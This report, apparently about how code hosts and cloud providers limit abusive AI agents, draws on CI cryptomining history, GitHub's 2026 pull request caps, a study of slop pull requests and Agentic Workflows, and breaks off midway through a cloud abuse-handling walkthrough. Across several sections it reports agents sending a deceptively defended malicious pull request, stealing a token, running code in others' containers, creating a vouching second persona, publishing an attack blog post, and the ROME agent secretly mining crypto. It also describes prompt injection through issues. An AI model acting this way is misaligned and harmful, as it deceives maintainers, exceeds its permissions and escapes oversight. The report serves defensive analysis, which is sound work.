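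GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* suggests that maintainers use a contributor licence agreement, a short legal form about the rights to submitted code, as a "human detector". Contributors have to sign it in a browser on a separate website, which agents currently do badly. Most maintainers also don't want to give an agent that much access to their accounts. If the check works, it shows that a person was there to sign, but an agent may still have written all of the code.

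GitHub could test its own detector more rigorously than outsiders can. It runs Copilot's cloud sessions, so it knows which pull requests came from them, even if their public marks later disappeared. It could hide the marks from the detector and publish the share of these pull requests that the detector still identified. The result would apply only to Copilot, but it would give outsiders a first idea of how many agent pull requests GitHub's count misses.

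## What did the abuse of free build servers teach platforms?

CI services run almost any program that a user puts in a project, and until 2020 many did so free for anyone who signed up. This attracted cryptocurrency miners, who could turn processor time into money without needing a customer or a stolen password. A mining program repeats a calculation in competition with other miners and earns coins roughly in proportion to the computing power it contributes. Earlier abuse of CI amounted to little more than spam or the odd unauthorised website, according to *Cryptocurrency is a disaster* (DeVault, 2021), a blog post by the founder of SourceHut, a small code host.

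Mining on CI services dates back to at least 2014, but it took off when cryptocurrency prices rose. The total value of cryptocurrencies grew from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, according to LayerCI, a CI company. Miners had also lost an older source of free computing. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that miners used to run their code in website visitors' browsers, until changes to the main currencies demanded more power than a browser could supply. CI runners were more powerful, and mining was harder to spot there because building and testing software also keeps a processor busy.

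The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* describes the usual cycle, in which a gang registered an account, mined cryptocurrency until the free allowance ran out, and registered another. LayerCI found one GitHub project that made a new commit every hour, and each commit started mining jobs at four other CI companies. The project earned about $77 a month at the coin's peak price. Another miner made about $2.50 a month from each copy of the program. LayerCI estimated that 60 copies would pay as much as a full-time job in Vietnam, where the miner seemed to live.

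Other customers felt the effects. On 3 March 2021, abuse delayed CI jobs at GitLab for about eight hours, according to GitLab's incident record *The shared_runner_queues SLI of the ci-runners service* (2021). Docker, which built software packages for its users for free, saw build hours double in April. It had closed about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of that month, and about 2,200 more miners appeared the following week (Docker, 2021).

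### How much mining researchers found

Every miner has to specify where the coins should go and, usually, which mining pool to join. Li and colleagues searched GitHub projects and CI logs for these details and found 1,974 cases of mining between 2014 and 2021, involving 607 GitHub accounts. Their poster at the 2022 NDSS security conference reports 23 affected CI platforms in its graphic and 11 "mainstream" ones in its abstract. Some mining lasted as long as 33 months. Total revenue was a little over $20,000 a month, which is small given how many platforms were affected. All these figures are minimums because the search could find only miners who left their details readable.

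In October 2022 the security company Sysdig reported a single cryptomining operation that it named PURPLEURCHIN. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) lists more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 accounts at the hosting service Heroku and 900 at the CI service Buddy. Some later reports, including HKCERT's *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources*, give 300 GitHub accounts, but Sysdig's own list has just over 40 usernames, so this report uses the lower figure.

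Sysdig had seen only a small part of the operation. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023, identified more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. The operation peaked in November 2022, after Sysdig had published its findings, at three to five new GitHub accounts a minute, so exposure evidently did not stop it.

### What platforms changed and what it cost honest users

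Many providers first cut their free allowances. GitLab announced a cut to its free CI allowance in September 2020, and Travis CI, then popular with open-source projects, followed in November. Under Travis CI's *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), public projects without a paid plan got a single allotment of 10,000 credits, enough for about 1,000 minutes on Linux. Open-source projects could apply for more, which staff would review case by case.

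A thousand minutes would cover only five builds of a large project like EPICS, software for controlling scientific instruments. EPICS (2020) warned its users that one build could take about 190 minutes. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had relied on Travis CI for seven and a half years. *Bye bye Travis CI* (2021) explains that curl did not qualify as open source under the new rules because companies paid for its lead developer's work on it. The project used up its credits within days in June 2021 and moved 33 jobs to other services. The same level of service would have cost more than $249 a month.

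Other providers stopped offering free computing by default. Microsoft stopped giving it to new public projects on Azure Pipelines, its CI service, in February 2021. Machiraju (2021) said in *Change in Azure Pipelines Grant for Public Projects* that a "high percentage" of new public projects were mining or otherwise abusive. Users could later request the free allowance through a form, and Microsoft promised a reply in two or three business days. Students complained in the comments that they could no longer do their coursework. SourceHut made CI a paid service from 1 May, which affected about half of its CI users. SourceHut's *builds.sr.ht migration* explains that it offered free service to anyone who wrote in to say they couldn't afford it. Docker ended free builds on 18 June.

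Heroku did not plan to start shutting down its free plans until 28 November 2022. It said its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. Its cheapest paid plan for running a program cost $7 a month. Heroku later offered students, but not other hobbyists, a credit of $13 a month for a year, and more than 17,000 students were soon receiving it.

GitLab kept its free tier, but from 17 May 2021 new free users had to provide a valid credit or debit card before they could use its runners. GitLab checked the card with a one-dollar authorisation and did not charge it (GitLab, 2021). New users who passed the check got 400 free minutes. The rule exempted existing users, those on paid, educational or open-source programmes, and those who connected their own machine as a runner. The check was trivial for a professional with a card, but it could exclude students and people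 in countries where cards are less common. In *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a GitLab forum thread about the change, one user in Indonesia said they had no card.

Miners on GitHub also copied other people's projects, added mining code to the copy and submitted the change to the original project as a pull request. The project's CI then ran the code automatically, and GitHub sometimes blocked the maintainer's account for it. In April 2021, GitHub announced that it would take action against the account that held the copy. It also stopped workflows from running on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approved them. Each revision needed a new approval. Newcomers therefore waited longer to find out whether their code passed the tests, and maintainers had one more thing to check. In July, after feedback from maintainers, GitHub (2021) added settings to control when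 approval was required.

### Whether mining fell or moved

Providers have published little data on how well any of this worked, partly because they keep their defences secret. GitLab's *Instance Resiliency*, a planning document, explains that many of the company's records on abuse are confidential so that abusers don't learn the details. The available evidence suggests that each measure helped for a while.

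The clearest evidence is from Microsoft, which stopped automatically giving free computing to new public projects. A month later, Machiraju reported in *Change in Azure Pipelines Grant for Private Projects* (2021) that this had stopped abuse in those projects, but that the abuse had shifted to private ones. Microsoft then restricted private projects too.

GitLab's card check also reduced mining at first. But by September 2021 mining was rising again because some miners were using one card to validate many accounts, according to GitLab's *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*. GitLab had not been storing anything that could link those accounts. Its staff proposed keeping a few details of each card, such as the last four digits, so that finding one abusive account could lead them to all the others validated with the same card.

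Soon after its 2020 cuts, Travis CI announced that it had brought abuse of its open-source offer "under control". In October 2021, it reported that miners were still using its free trials and began asking new trial users for a card. Miners also abused a CI service for open-source desktop software in June 2022. They returned in March 2023 and compromised all of its runners, its administrators wrote in *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2*. These miners may have moved there after larger companies shut them out, but the record doesn't establish where they came from.

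Even requiring everyone to pay would not have stopped all the mining. An engineer at the CI service CodeShip told The Record that some miners bought its cheap accounts and ran them at full capacity because this cost much less than renting the same computing power from a cloud provider. GitHub linked the growing number of abusers to rising coin prices, so any later decline could be due as much to the market as to the countermeasures.

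### The value and cost of an account

These episodes fit a simple model. Let v be the value that an abuser extracts from one account and c the cost of obtaining it, including any card or phone number and the labour of signing up. With N accounts and a one-off cost F for writing the software, the abuser's profit is

N × (v − c) − F

Each new account adds to the abuser's profit if the value it yields, v, is greater than its cost, c. If v is only slightly greater than c, the abuser needs many accounts to recover the fixed cost, F, which helps explain why PURPLEURCHIN automated nearly everything. A platform can make abuse unprofitable by lowering v or raising c.

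Morin's estimates give an idea of how large v is. She estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month, and calculated that earning $137 from mining would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing time.

- $103,000 divided by $15 is about 6,900, so the miner would need that many accounts for a month.
- $137 divided by 6,900 accounts is about $0.02, which is v for one account over one month.
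- $103,000 divided by $137 is about 750, so GitHub would provide $750 of computing for each dollar the miner earned.

The $103,000 is what GitHub would have charged a paying customer for the cheapest suitable runner, and GitHub's own costs are presumably lower. What a miner earns per account also depends on the coin, its price and the length of the allowance. LayerCI's figure of $2.50 a month was for a program running constantly in 2021. Morin assumed that a free GitHub account offered about 33 hours a month. That is less than 5% of the month and would earn about 11 cents at LayerCI's rate, which is several times her estimate, but both amounts are only pennies per account.

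When v is two cents, a small increase in c is enough. Suppose a working card number costs a miner $1 and the platform accepts it for only one account. The account would have to survive for more than four years to pay for the card. But if the platform lets the same card validate 50 accounts, c falls to two cents and the miner breaks even. GitLab found this weakness in its check. It now refuses cards and phone numbers associated with banned users, and asks for more proof from riskier sign-ups. According to GitLab's *Identity verification*, everyone confirms an email address, medium-risk users also confirm a phone number, and high-risk users may also have to provide a card. Phone checks are unavailable in 15 places, including China, Indonesia and Pakistan.

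Stolen cards also weaken the check. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid bills, including one for $190, and concluded that the operation had signed up for some services with false or stolen card details. An abuser who never intends to pay can use far more than the free allowance.

Lowering v can do less harm to honest users if it targets mining specifically. Li and colleagues designed Cijitter, which inserts short delays into CI jobs. The delays add up in mining, which is a long series of timed tasks, but barely affect an ordinary build. In their tests, the delays made mining unprofitable and slowed 94.3% of ordinary jobs by less than 10%. A smaller free allowance also lowers v, but it takes the same minutes from everyone, and the loss may hurt a large honest project more than a miner with thousands of accounts.

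### Which countermeasures work against agents

Mining needs sustained computing and earns little per account, whereas an agent that misuses a platform may need only one account for an hour and may gain something worth far more than two cents. The hackerbot-claw account obtained a token for the security tool Trivy. A card charge of one dollar, or even a hundred, would hardly have deterred an operator who wanted that token.

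For some agents, v isn't an amount of money. The agents in the AISI test were trying to complete a hacking exercise. Unless an operator gives an agent a budget, it has no particular reason to weigh the price of an account against its value. A sign-up check then works only if the agent can't get past it. Mythos 5 gave up at the sign-up check in one of AISI's later simulations, but the agents in the real test had managed to register. A card check would probably have stopped more of them, unless an operator had given them a card or they had found one.

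Free allowances do little to restrain such an agent, since an hour is only about 3% of the monthly allowance in Morin's example. Limits on computing time are still useful against a badly configured agent that runs jobs all night, or thousands of agents at once. Limits on other activity, such as opening pull requests, are a separate matter. Charging for CI would deter a determined operator even less, because the operator may already be paying more for the model than a basic CI account costs. Cijitter is too specialised to help, because an agent's commands look like ordinary development work and don't depend on winning a race.

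CAPTCHAs were already failing before AI agents arrived. In 2022, PURPLEURCHIN's software got past GitHub's CAPTCHAs with simple image analysis, and current AI models are much more capable.

Linking accounts through shared cards or phone numbers should also help against an operator who keeps returning after a ban, or an agent that creates a second persona to vouch for the first, as in the myNetwork dispute. It can't catch an agent with a single new account and no history. Whether platforms should go further and tie every account to a named person is a larger question than they faced with mining.

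The approval step carries over best because it works regardless of the attacker's goal or number of accounts. A stranger's code waits until a maintainer agrees to run it, whether it would mine coins or steal a token. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, maintainers can still choose when to require approval, and GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days.

The approval step has gaps. Hackerbot-claw's code ran in at least three projects almost five years after GitHub introduced it. Some workflows start without approval because they use the project's own version of the workflow file, which GitHub treats as trusted, but a badly written one can still run a stranger's commands. An agent can also get one harmless fix accepted, after which it is no longer a first-time contributor. The step also depends on maintainers checking carefully, and they have less attention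 to give each pull request now that agents send so many.

GitHub applies the same precaution to its own agent. By default, a person must approve workflows before they run on changes by Copilot's coding agent, since the workflows may have access to tokens and other secrets. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and in March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn off this requirement, as its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. Projects that do so lose the safeguard that best fits agents.

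### Agents and free computing since 2025

At least one case of agents using free computing without permission is well documented. During the AISI test in July 2026, one agent's code ran in dozens of Dependabot's containers. The agent was trying to complete its exercise, not to earn money, and it used very little computing compared with a cryptocurrency miner. A limit on minutes would not have prevented it.

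AI companies' crawlers, which collect text and code from websites, have been a much larger burden. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) compared them with the miners of four years earlier. He was spending 20% to 100% of his working time each week keeping them from overwhelming SourceHut, which still had dozens of brief outages a week. Crawlers only download pages, so they aren't agents in the sense used here, and a card check on CI doesn't stop them. But as with mining, others were using a small provider's resources for their own computing needs.

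Free access to AI models has also become a target. On 10 April 2026, GitHub (2026) stopped offering new free trials of Copilot Pro after "a significant rise in abuse", and three days later it paused existing trials. It did not say who was responsible or whether they used agents.

Ten days after the first pause, GitHub also paused new sign-ups for several paid Copilot plans, this time because of legitimate use. Agents running in parallel for long periods were using far more computing than GitHub had designed the plans to support. A GitHub vice-president, quoted in The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics*, said a handful of requests now commonly cost more than a plan's price. Those sign-ups were still paused on 1 June, when GitHub (2026) introduced budgets that let administrators cap each user's total consumption.

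If a few requests can cost GitHub more than a month's subscription, a free trial of an AI model is worth far more to an abuser than a free CI account, which could earn a miner two cents a month. A card check that would make mining unprofitable may cost too little to deter abuse of an AI trial, so a cap on usage is likely to matter more.

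## What can a code host limit without knowing who is an agent?

GitHub can limit some activity without detecting agents, because many controls use facts it already has, such as how many pull requests an account has open, how many requests it sent in the past hour, and whether it has write access to a project (permission to change it directly). These controls apply equally to people, scripts and agents, so they avoid the mistakes a detector will sometimes make when it classifies an account or an action. GitHub added several of them in 2026, mostly to protect maintainers from the growing number of pull requests.

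### From closing pull requests to capping them

Before 2026, maintainers had few tools to limit a flood of contributions. GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes an older setting that stops some groups of users from commenting or opening pull requests, but GitHub built it to cool down arguments, and at first it expired after 24 hours. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explained the need for further limits: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

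On 13 February, GitHub (2026) let maintainers turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones, or allow only collaborators, the people with write access, to open them. Under the second setting, everyone else can still read and comment on pull requests. Turning them off suits a project that only publishes a copy of code developed elsewhere. For most other projects, both settings are blunt because they block helpful strangers as well as spammers.

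On 17 June, GitHub (2026) introduced a cap on the number of pull requests that each user without write access may have open in a project at once. A user who reaches the cap has to close one, or wait for a maintainer to merge one, before opening another. Drafts don't count toward the cap. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, without giving them write access.

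Pull requests by Copilot or another agent count towards the user's cap, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. When an agent works under its operator's account, GitHub can apply this rule without detecting the agent, and running ten agents under that account doesn't raise the cap.

Maintainers can set the cap anywhere from 1 to 1,000. The GRASS project, which makes open-source mapping software, chose 20 to avoid bothering its regular contributors. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) explained that he had also left the bypass list empty so that the project would still have some protection if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account, and another member, Karlovská (2026), thought a cap of two or three might improve the quality of contributions.

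By the end of June, GitHub also let maintainers allow only people with write access to open issues (bug reports and requests), according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* announced that an organisation could set the same pull request cap for all its projects at once. GitHub also added a way to archive a pull request, which closes and locks it and hides it from everyone except the project's administrators, according to the newsletter Main Branch. In October, GitHub curbed private vulnerability reports, which are confidential notices of security flaws. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, took this as an admission that a process relying on human maintainers doesn't scale.

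In June, GitHub planned to replace hand-made bypass lists with automatic exemptions based on signals such as an earlier merged pull request in the project, the account's age or membership of an organisation. These exemptions seem to have arrived by mid-November, but the evidence is thin. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which describes them as new, is an AI-generated article. GitHub has also considered letting projects require a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request.

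GitHub acknowledges that per-project caps don't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects, and in June it was still exploring controls for that. The Kai Gritun account, for example, sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, so a cap of one in each would have held back at most eight.

### What maintainers flag as slop

GitHub has published maintainers' praise for the caps, but no figures on their effect. The best indirect evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). "Slop" is a common name for low-quality AI output that people produce quickly and in bulk.

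The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". Maintainers often rename a pull request this way when they reject it. The search returned 1,959 matches up to the end of July 2026. One researcher checked them all by hand and removed 173 false positives, which left 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects.

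The earliest of these pull requests dated from July 2024. Monthly counts stayed in single figures until the second half of 2025, then climbed to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. Projects closed 97.9% of the pull requests without merging them, half of these within about six and a half hours, and merged only 11. Contributors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI in just 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

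The flagged pull requests were ordinary in size. The median one had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues used for comparison. Maintainers in the older study had merged about 85% of pull requests, far more than of the flagged ones. A limit on the size of a change would therefore stop a few enormous pull requests but let most of the slop through. Requiring a linked issue would do little more, because two-thirds of the flagged pull requests already had one.

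The study also casts doubt on how much a cap per person can achieve. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had sent only one. Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, received 291 from 256 people, so a cap of one would have held back at most 35. Transformers, a machine-learning library from Hugging Face, received 454 from 298 people, so the same cap would have held back at most 156. Caps restrain a few prolific contributors, but these two projects mainly had many people sending one pull request each.

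A cap also limits how many pull requests can be waiting at once, not the total submitted. When a maintainer rejects a bad pull request, which these maintainers typically did within hours, another can be submitted in its place.

Of the flagged pull requests, 327 were from June and 335 were from July, so the number barely changed after GitHub introduced the cap in mid-June. This is weak evidence that caps don't work, because the researchers didn't record which projects had turned the cap on.

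Raskin and colleagues then read the discussions to find out why maintainers had closed or flagged each pull request. The table lists the ten most common reasons among the 1,779 pull requests that were still online. Some pull requests had more than one reason.

| Reason the maintainer gave | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
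| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The changes were pointless | 92 |
| It broke the project's other rules for contributors | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| It duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| It lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
| It didn't fix the problem | 64 |

By the researchers' own count, about a quarter of the pull requests got no explanation, although they write that it was most of them. Of these 439, 339 were in Click and Transformers. The researchers suspect that tired maintainers stop explaining themselves, though some projects may have a policy of not answering.

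These numbers probably understate the problem, because the search found only projects that use particular words, and many maintainers simply close bad pull requests. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of the word "slop". The study also can't establish that AI wrote every flagged change, since a beginner can write poor code without AI.

### Relief for maintainers and the burden on newcomers

The maintainers GitHub quotes say the cap brought relief. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said it had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said it kept outside contributions at a level the project could handle. GitHub chose these quotations for a post promoting the feature, so they show that caps have helped some projects but not how often.

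GitHub has also conceded that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it made them optional. When it introduced the February settings, one developer called them "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and proposed that GitHub detect agents' pull requests and let projects block only those. Visual Studio Magazine found no direct reply from GitHub. Other developers answered that maintainers have always been free to refuse outside work. Blocking only agents' pull requests would be fairer to newcomers if it worked, but it depends on a detector, and the published detectors miss many agents and mistake many people for agents.

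The measures affect beginners very differently. A cap of two or three pull requests hardly affects someone offering a single bug fix, whereas a project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators excludes that person entirely. Automatic exemptions fall in between. They help people with an existing record, which a newcomer lacks, but they also help an agent whose operator lets it use a ten-year-old account.

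Some projects go further and judge contributors by their profiles. Transformers uses a bot that flags accounts for signs such as being new or having copied unusually many repositories within 24 hours. An eager student could easily show the same signs. Only 4.1% of authors in the study protested at the flag or the closure. Raskin and colleagues find it mildly reassuring about the flags' accuracy that so few did, but a newcomer wrongly accused of sending slop may leave without protesting.

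Raskin and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 repositories. It found that the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share merged fell. The share fell more for one-time contributors than for others. The one-time contributors' work may have got worse, or maintainers may have become quicker to dismiss strangers.

### Projects' own rules

Projects' AI policies vary widely. Click bans AI-generated contributions, and Transformers bans them from first-time contributors. The trading program freqtrade allows AI but requires authors to disclose it. The code-checking tool typescript-eslint allows it as long as a person writes the pull request's description. Codeberg, a smaller code host, has banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service.

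A ban is hard to enforce because someone has to decide whether AI wrote the code. A disclosure rule relies on honesty, which the 13.9% figure suggests is uncommon among people whose work maintainers reject. The Kubernetes project, which develops a widely used system for running software across many machines, instead requires a person to understand and answer for each change. A reviewer can apply this rule without determining who wrote the code, by asking why a line is there and judging the answer. The rule also doesn't penalize careful developers for using an agent.

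Asking questions takes the reviewer's time, which the project was short of, and the answers may come from the agent. In the AISI test in July, an agent defended its malicious pull request well enough to make Demir doubt his findings.

Other projects ask for evidence that software can check. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, uses a bot that closes pull requests that lack proof of testing, such as a screenshot. In the study, bots closed or flagged 79 pull requests for breaking contribution rules, most often for ignoring the project's template. These checks take maintainers little effort and don't depend on who the author is. But agents are good at following templates, so the checks will probably catch fewer of them over time.

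Ghostty, a terminal program, has moved towards inviting contributors and requires a discussion before anyone submits code. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which trusted maintainers must vouch for newcomers before they can take part. Maintainers can use it without deciding whether a newcomer uses AI. But they still have to judge strangers, only earlier, and the system favours people who already know someone on the project.

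### Limits that protect the servers

GitHub also protects its own servers by limiting how often an account may send API requests. But a single request can fetch a lot of data, so the number of requests is a poor measure of load. In September 2025, GitHub therefore added limits on the resources that requests consume through GraphQL, the interface that allows such large queries (GitHub, 2025).

Load became a much bigger problem in 2026. GitHub said in June that developers were merging more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. According to CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, GitHub had already raised its planned capacity increase from tenfold to thirtyfold in April and linked the change to agents.

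GitHub counted nine incidents of degraded service in May, five in August and eight in October (the October count is from Oleksy (2026), *GitHub availability report*). The counts are a poor guide to severity, since August had the fewest incidents of the three months but also a major outage on the 17th, which GitHub described in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. According to headlines collected on ChangeRadar's *GitHub* page, the outage lasted seven to eight hours. One headline reported that GitHub had traced it to a failure of critical infrastructure. Another gave a compatible explanation, a shortage of capacity after AI-driven use grew faster than GitHub's automatic scaling could add machines.

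Demand from agents also affected sales. GitHub had paused sign-ups for several Copilot plans earlier in the year. On 1 September, it began to reopen the business and enterprise plans to customers paying by card or PayPal. GitHub (2026) said it was vetting accounts more strictly and taking payment for each user before granting access, to make Copilot more available and reliable. Existing customers using these payment methods also had to pay in advance from October.

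GitHub bases its usage limits on how much work its systems can handle or how much it can afford to provide, so they stop a harmful agent only if it is also a heavy user. A company running hundreds of harmless agents overnight may hit a rate limit, while an agent that submits one malicious change puts almost no load on the servers. A limit set for safety has to depend on how much damage an action could do.

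The same measure can serve both capacity and safety. Stricter vetting and payment in advance protect Copilot's capacity and also make it more expensive for someone GitHub has banned to return. But GitHub may change a limit it has tuned for capacity for reasons unrelated to safety. If GitHub buys more servers, it can let everyone send more requests, including anyone scanning for weak projects.

### Permissions that limit the damage

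GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, and GitHub designed its main limits around the damage an agent could do. Maintainers use it for chores such as sorting new issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation. It became generally available on free and paid plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

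A typical run has five steps:

1. The maintainer describes the task in ordinary English. A header above the description lists what starts the workflow, what the agent may read and which kinds of change it may request. A program converts this file into a normal Actions workflow.
2. The agent, which may be Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini, runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. By default it can read the project but not change it. Sensitive credentials stay in other jobs, where the agent can't reach them.
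3. To make a change, such as opening an issue or a pull request, the agent writes a structured request. GitHub calls this a "safe output".
4. A separate check scans the request for anything suspicious.
5. Another job, with permission for that type of action, carries out the request. The maintainer can require a person to approve it first.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documentation presents this separation partly as a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a stranger posts an issue containing hidden instructions to delete the project's releases. The agent may be fooled, but it has no permission to delete anything, and no later job will do so unless the maintainer has allowed that kind of request. If the maintainer has allowed comments, the stranger can still trick the agent into posting a misleading one. The design limits the damage without relying on the agent's judgement or on knowing who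 wrote the issue.

The system can also now run agents in micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines. In projects that belong to an organisation with a Copilot plan, workflows no longer need a stored, long-lived personal access token, which could leak (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). A default budget stops each run at 1,000 AI credits, or $10 of model use. This prevents an expensive accident, but it is a weak safety limit because $10 pays for a lot of work, including harmful work. Claude Code's review of hackerbot-claw's second attack on ambient-code cost 39 cents.

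The protections don't cover workflows to which a maintainer has given direct write permission, or custom jobs the maintainer has added, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A project can therefore use Agentic Workflows and still have an agent with broad powers. GitHub's output manager also can't confirm the result of some types of output that pass work to other systems. GitHub warns that the manager doesn't undo actions that have already succeeded.

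Inside an agentic workflow, the agent repairing the date library could propose its fix but couldn't use its own token to alter somebody else's project. If the agent found another token in a settings file, however, it would carry whatever permissions its owner had given it. Only the firewall could then stop the agent from using that token to alter the other project.

The largest gap is that these protections are voluntary. If an operator runs an agent on a laptop, using a token that has broad permissions, neither the operator nor the people the agent deals with get them. An operator who wants to do harm has no reason to use Agentic Workflows, and GitHub hasn't said how many projects do.

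### One well-made malicious change

A limit on volume can't prevent a harm that takes only one action. The agent in the AISI test sent a single malicious pull request to myNetwork, which any cap that lets outsiders contribute would have allowed. Closing pull requests to outsiders would have blocked it, but would also have blocked every honest outsider. GitHub requires maintainers to approve a newcomer's workflow runs. This delays when the newcomer's code can run on the project's CI service, but doesn't stop a maintainer from merging it.

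Tools for reducing slop aren't designed to find malicious code. In the study of flagged pull requests, maintainers suspected malicious code in only three. A capable attacker's pull request is likely to address a real issue, pass the tests and follow the template, so it may look better than most other pull requests.

Limits on outsiders also miss attacks from trusted accounts. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024, somebody hid a backdoor in xz, a common compression tool, after spending about two years earning a maintainer's trust. The Shai-Hulud worm later spread through npm packages. In both cases, the malicious releases came from developer accounts the projects already trusted, which caps exempt by design. Chiang argues that open-source projects mainly lack code reviewers and careful management of permissions.

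Pull request caps don't limit what an agent does in its own repositories or on its own blog, either. They wouldn't have prevented MJ Rathbun's blog post about Shambaugh, or the 145 repositories that another agent created during the AISI test. GitHub can limit how many repositories an account creates, but that wouldn't stop an agent from harassing somebody with a single blog post.

Content checks can stop a single harmful change if software can recognise the harm. Since September, projects have been able to block pull requests that expose a password or token, using a rule described in GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026). Whoever wrote the code, the rule prevents merging until the latest commit has been scanned and someone has resolved every alert. Malware, unlike an access token, has no fixed format, and its author can make it resemble ordinary code. Finding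 it still depends largely on a reviewer with enough time to read closely. Caps may help a little by shortening the review queue.

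## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

Operators often run their agents on machines rented from a cloud provider. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, and Google Cloud. A code host can close an agent's account, but a cloud provider can switch off the machine the agent runs on once it has worked out which of its machines is causing harm.

### What a provider observes

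Providers keep records on each customer, mostly to send correct bills and keep their systems running:

- Billing records contain the customer's payment method and any missed payments. Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide* advises companies that resell Azure to investigate customers who often change cards or other payment methods.
- Management requests are commands to create, change or delete machines and storage. Each arrives with a key, a time and a network address. Microsoft raises an alert when a customer's use of the system that handles these commands is unusual, according to Microsoft's *Security alerts reference guide*.
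- Network metadata covers the addresses a machine connects to, when it does so and how much data it sends.
- Resource use covers processor time, memory and storage. Microsoft also alerts some resellers to unusual computing, cryptocurrency mining and machine-learning activity.

Firewall alerts on Alibaba's cloud exposed an AI agent's attempt to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers affiliated with the company were training the agent, called ROME, and had not instructed it to mine, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes a burst of alerts from the training servers, including some for attempts to reach the internal network and for traffic that looked like mining.

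The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. They identified the agent by matching the times of the firewall's alerts with their own logs of its commands. Alibaba Cloud could see that the traffic was abnormal, but only the customer had the logs showing that an agent caused it.

### What stays out of view

A provider can tell that a server is exchanging data with Anthropic or OpenAI, but it can't read the instructions and replies because customers encrypt most of their network traffic. Customers can also encrypt their stored files with keys they control.

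Providers also promise confidentiality, and few hospitals or banks would use them without it. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, the account managers and engineers who work with customers can't see the data in their projects. When somebody complains to AWS about a server, AWS shares information about the server only if the customer who controls it agrees.

Contracts affect what a provider may look for. Microsoft once allowed cryptocurrency mining on Azure but later banned it unless the customer had approval. Kelly Bissell said in a podcast from Microsoft (2025) that the ban gave the company the authority to detect and prevent mining. A general ban on agents is unlikely, since AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell services for running them. Providers can still act against an agent that sends spam or breaks into other computers, as they would against any other program.

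Until an agent does something like that, its server may look like any other. If a model provider runs the model, the server has little work to do, and its traffic resembles that of a company with a chatbot on its website. If the operator runs the model on rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, the server works much harder. But thousands of ordinary customers also run models on GPUs, and the provider can't tell from the load what the model is doing.

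Even verifying whether a customer is training a model or only running one is difficult. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain AI development, Barnett (2026) argues that the monitoring methods for this still have to advance beyond prototypes. Barnett is considering methods that would have to withstand interference by a hostile state, and a cloud provider looking for ordinary abuse could use less robust ones.

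### An abuse case, step by step

Suppose an agent on a rented server is trying to break into a small company's website.

1. **Alert or complaint.** The provider's software may notice the attack, or the company may report it. AWS asks for the address under attack, the time and time zone, and samples of the company's logs.
2. **Triage.** AWS sends an automatic confirmation, and its Trust & Safety team reviews the report. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* explains that the team identifies the customer partly by checking who was using the attacking network address at the time. Addresses pass from one customer to another, so a wrong time could point to the wrong customer.
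3. **Notice.** AWS emails the customer a copy of the complaint, with any logs. The customer can explain how they stopped the activity, dispute the complaint or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time.
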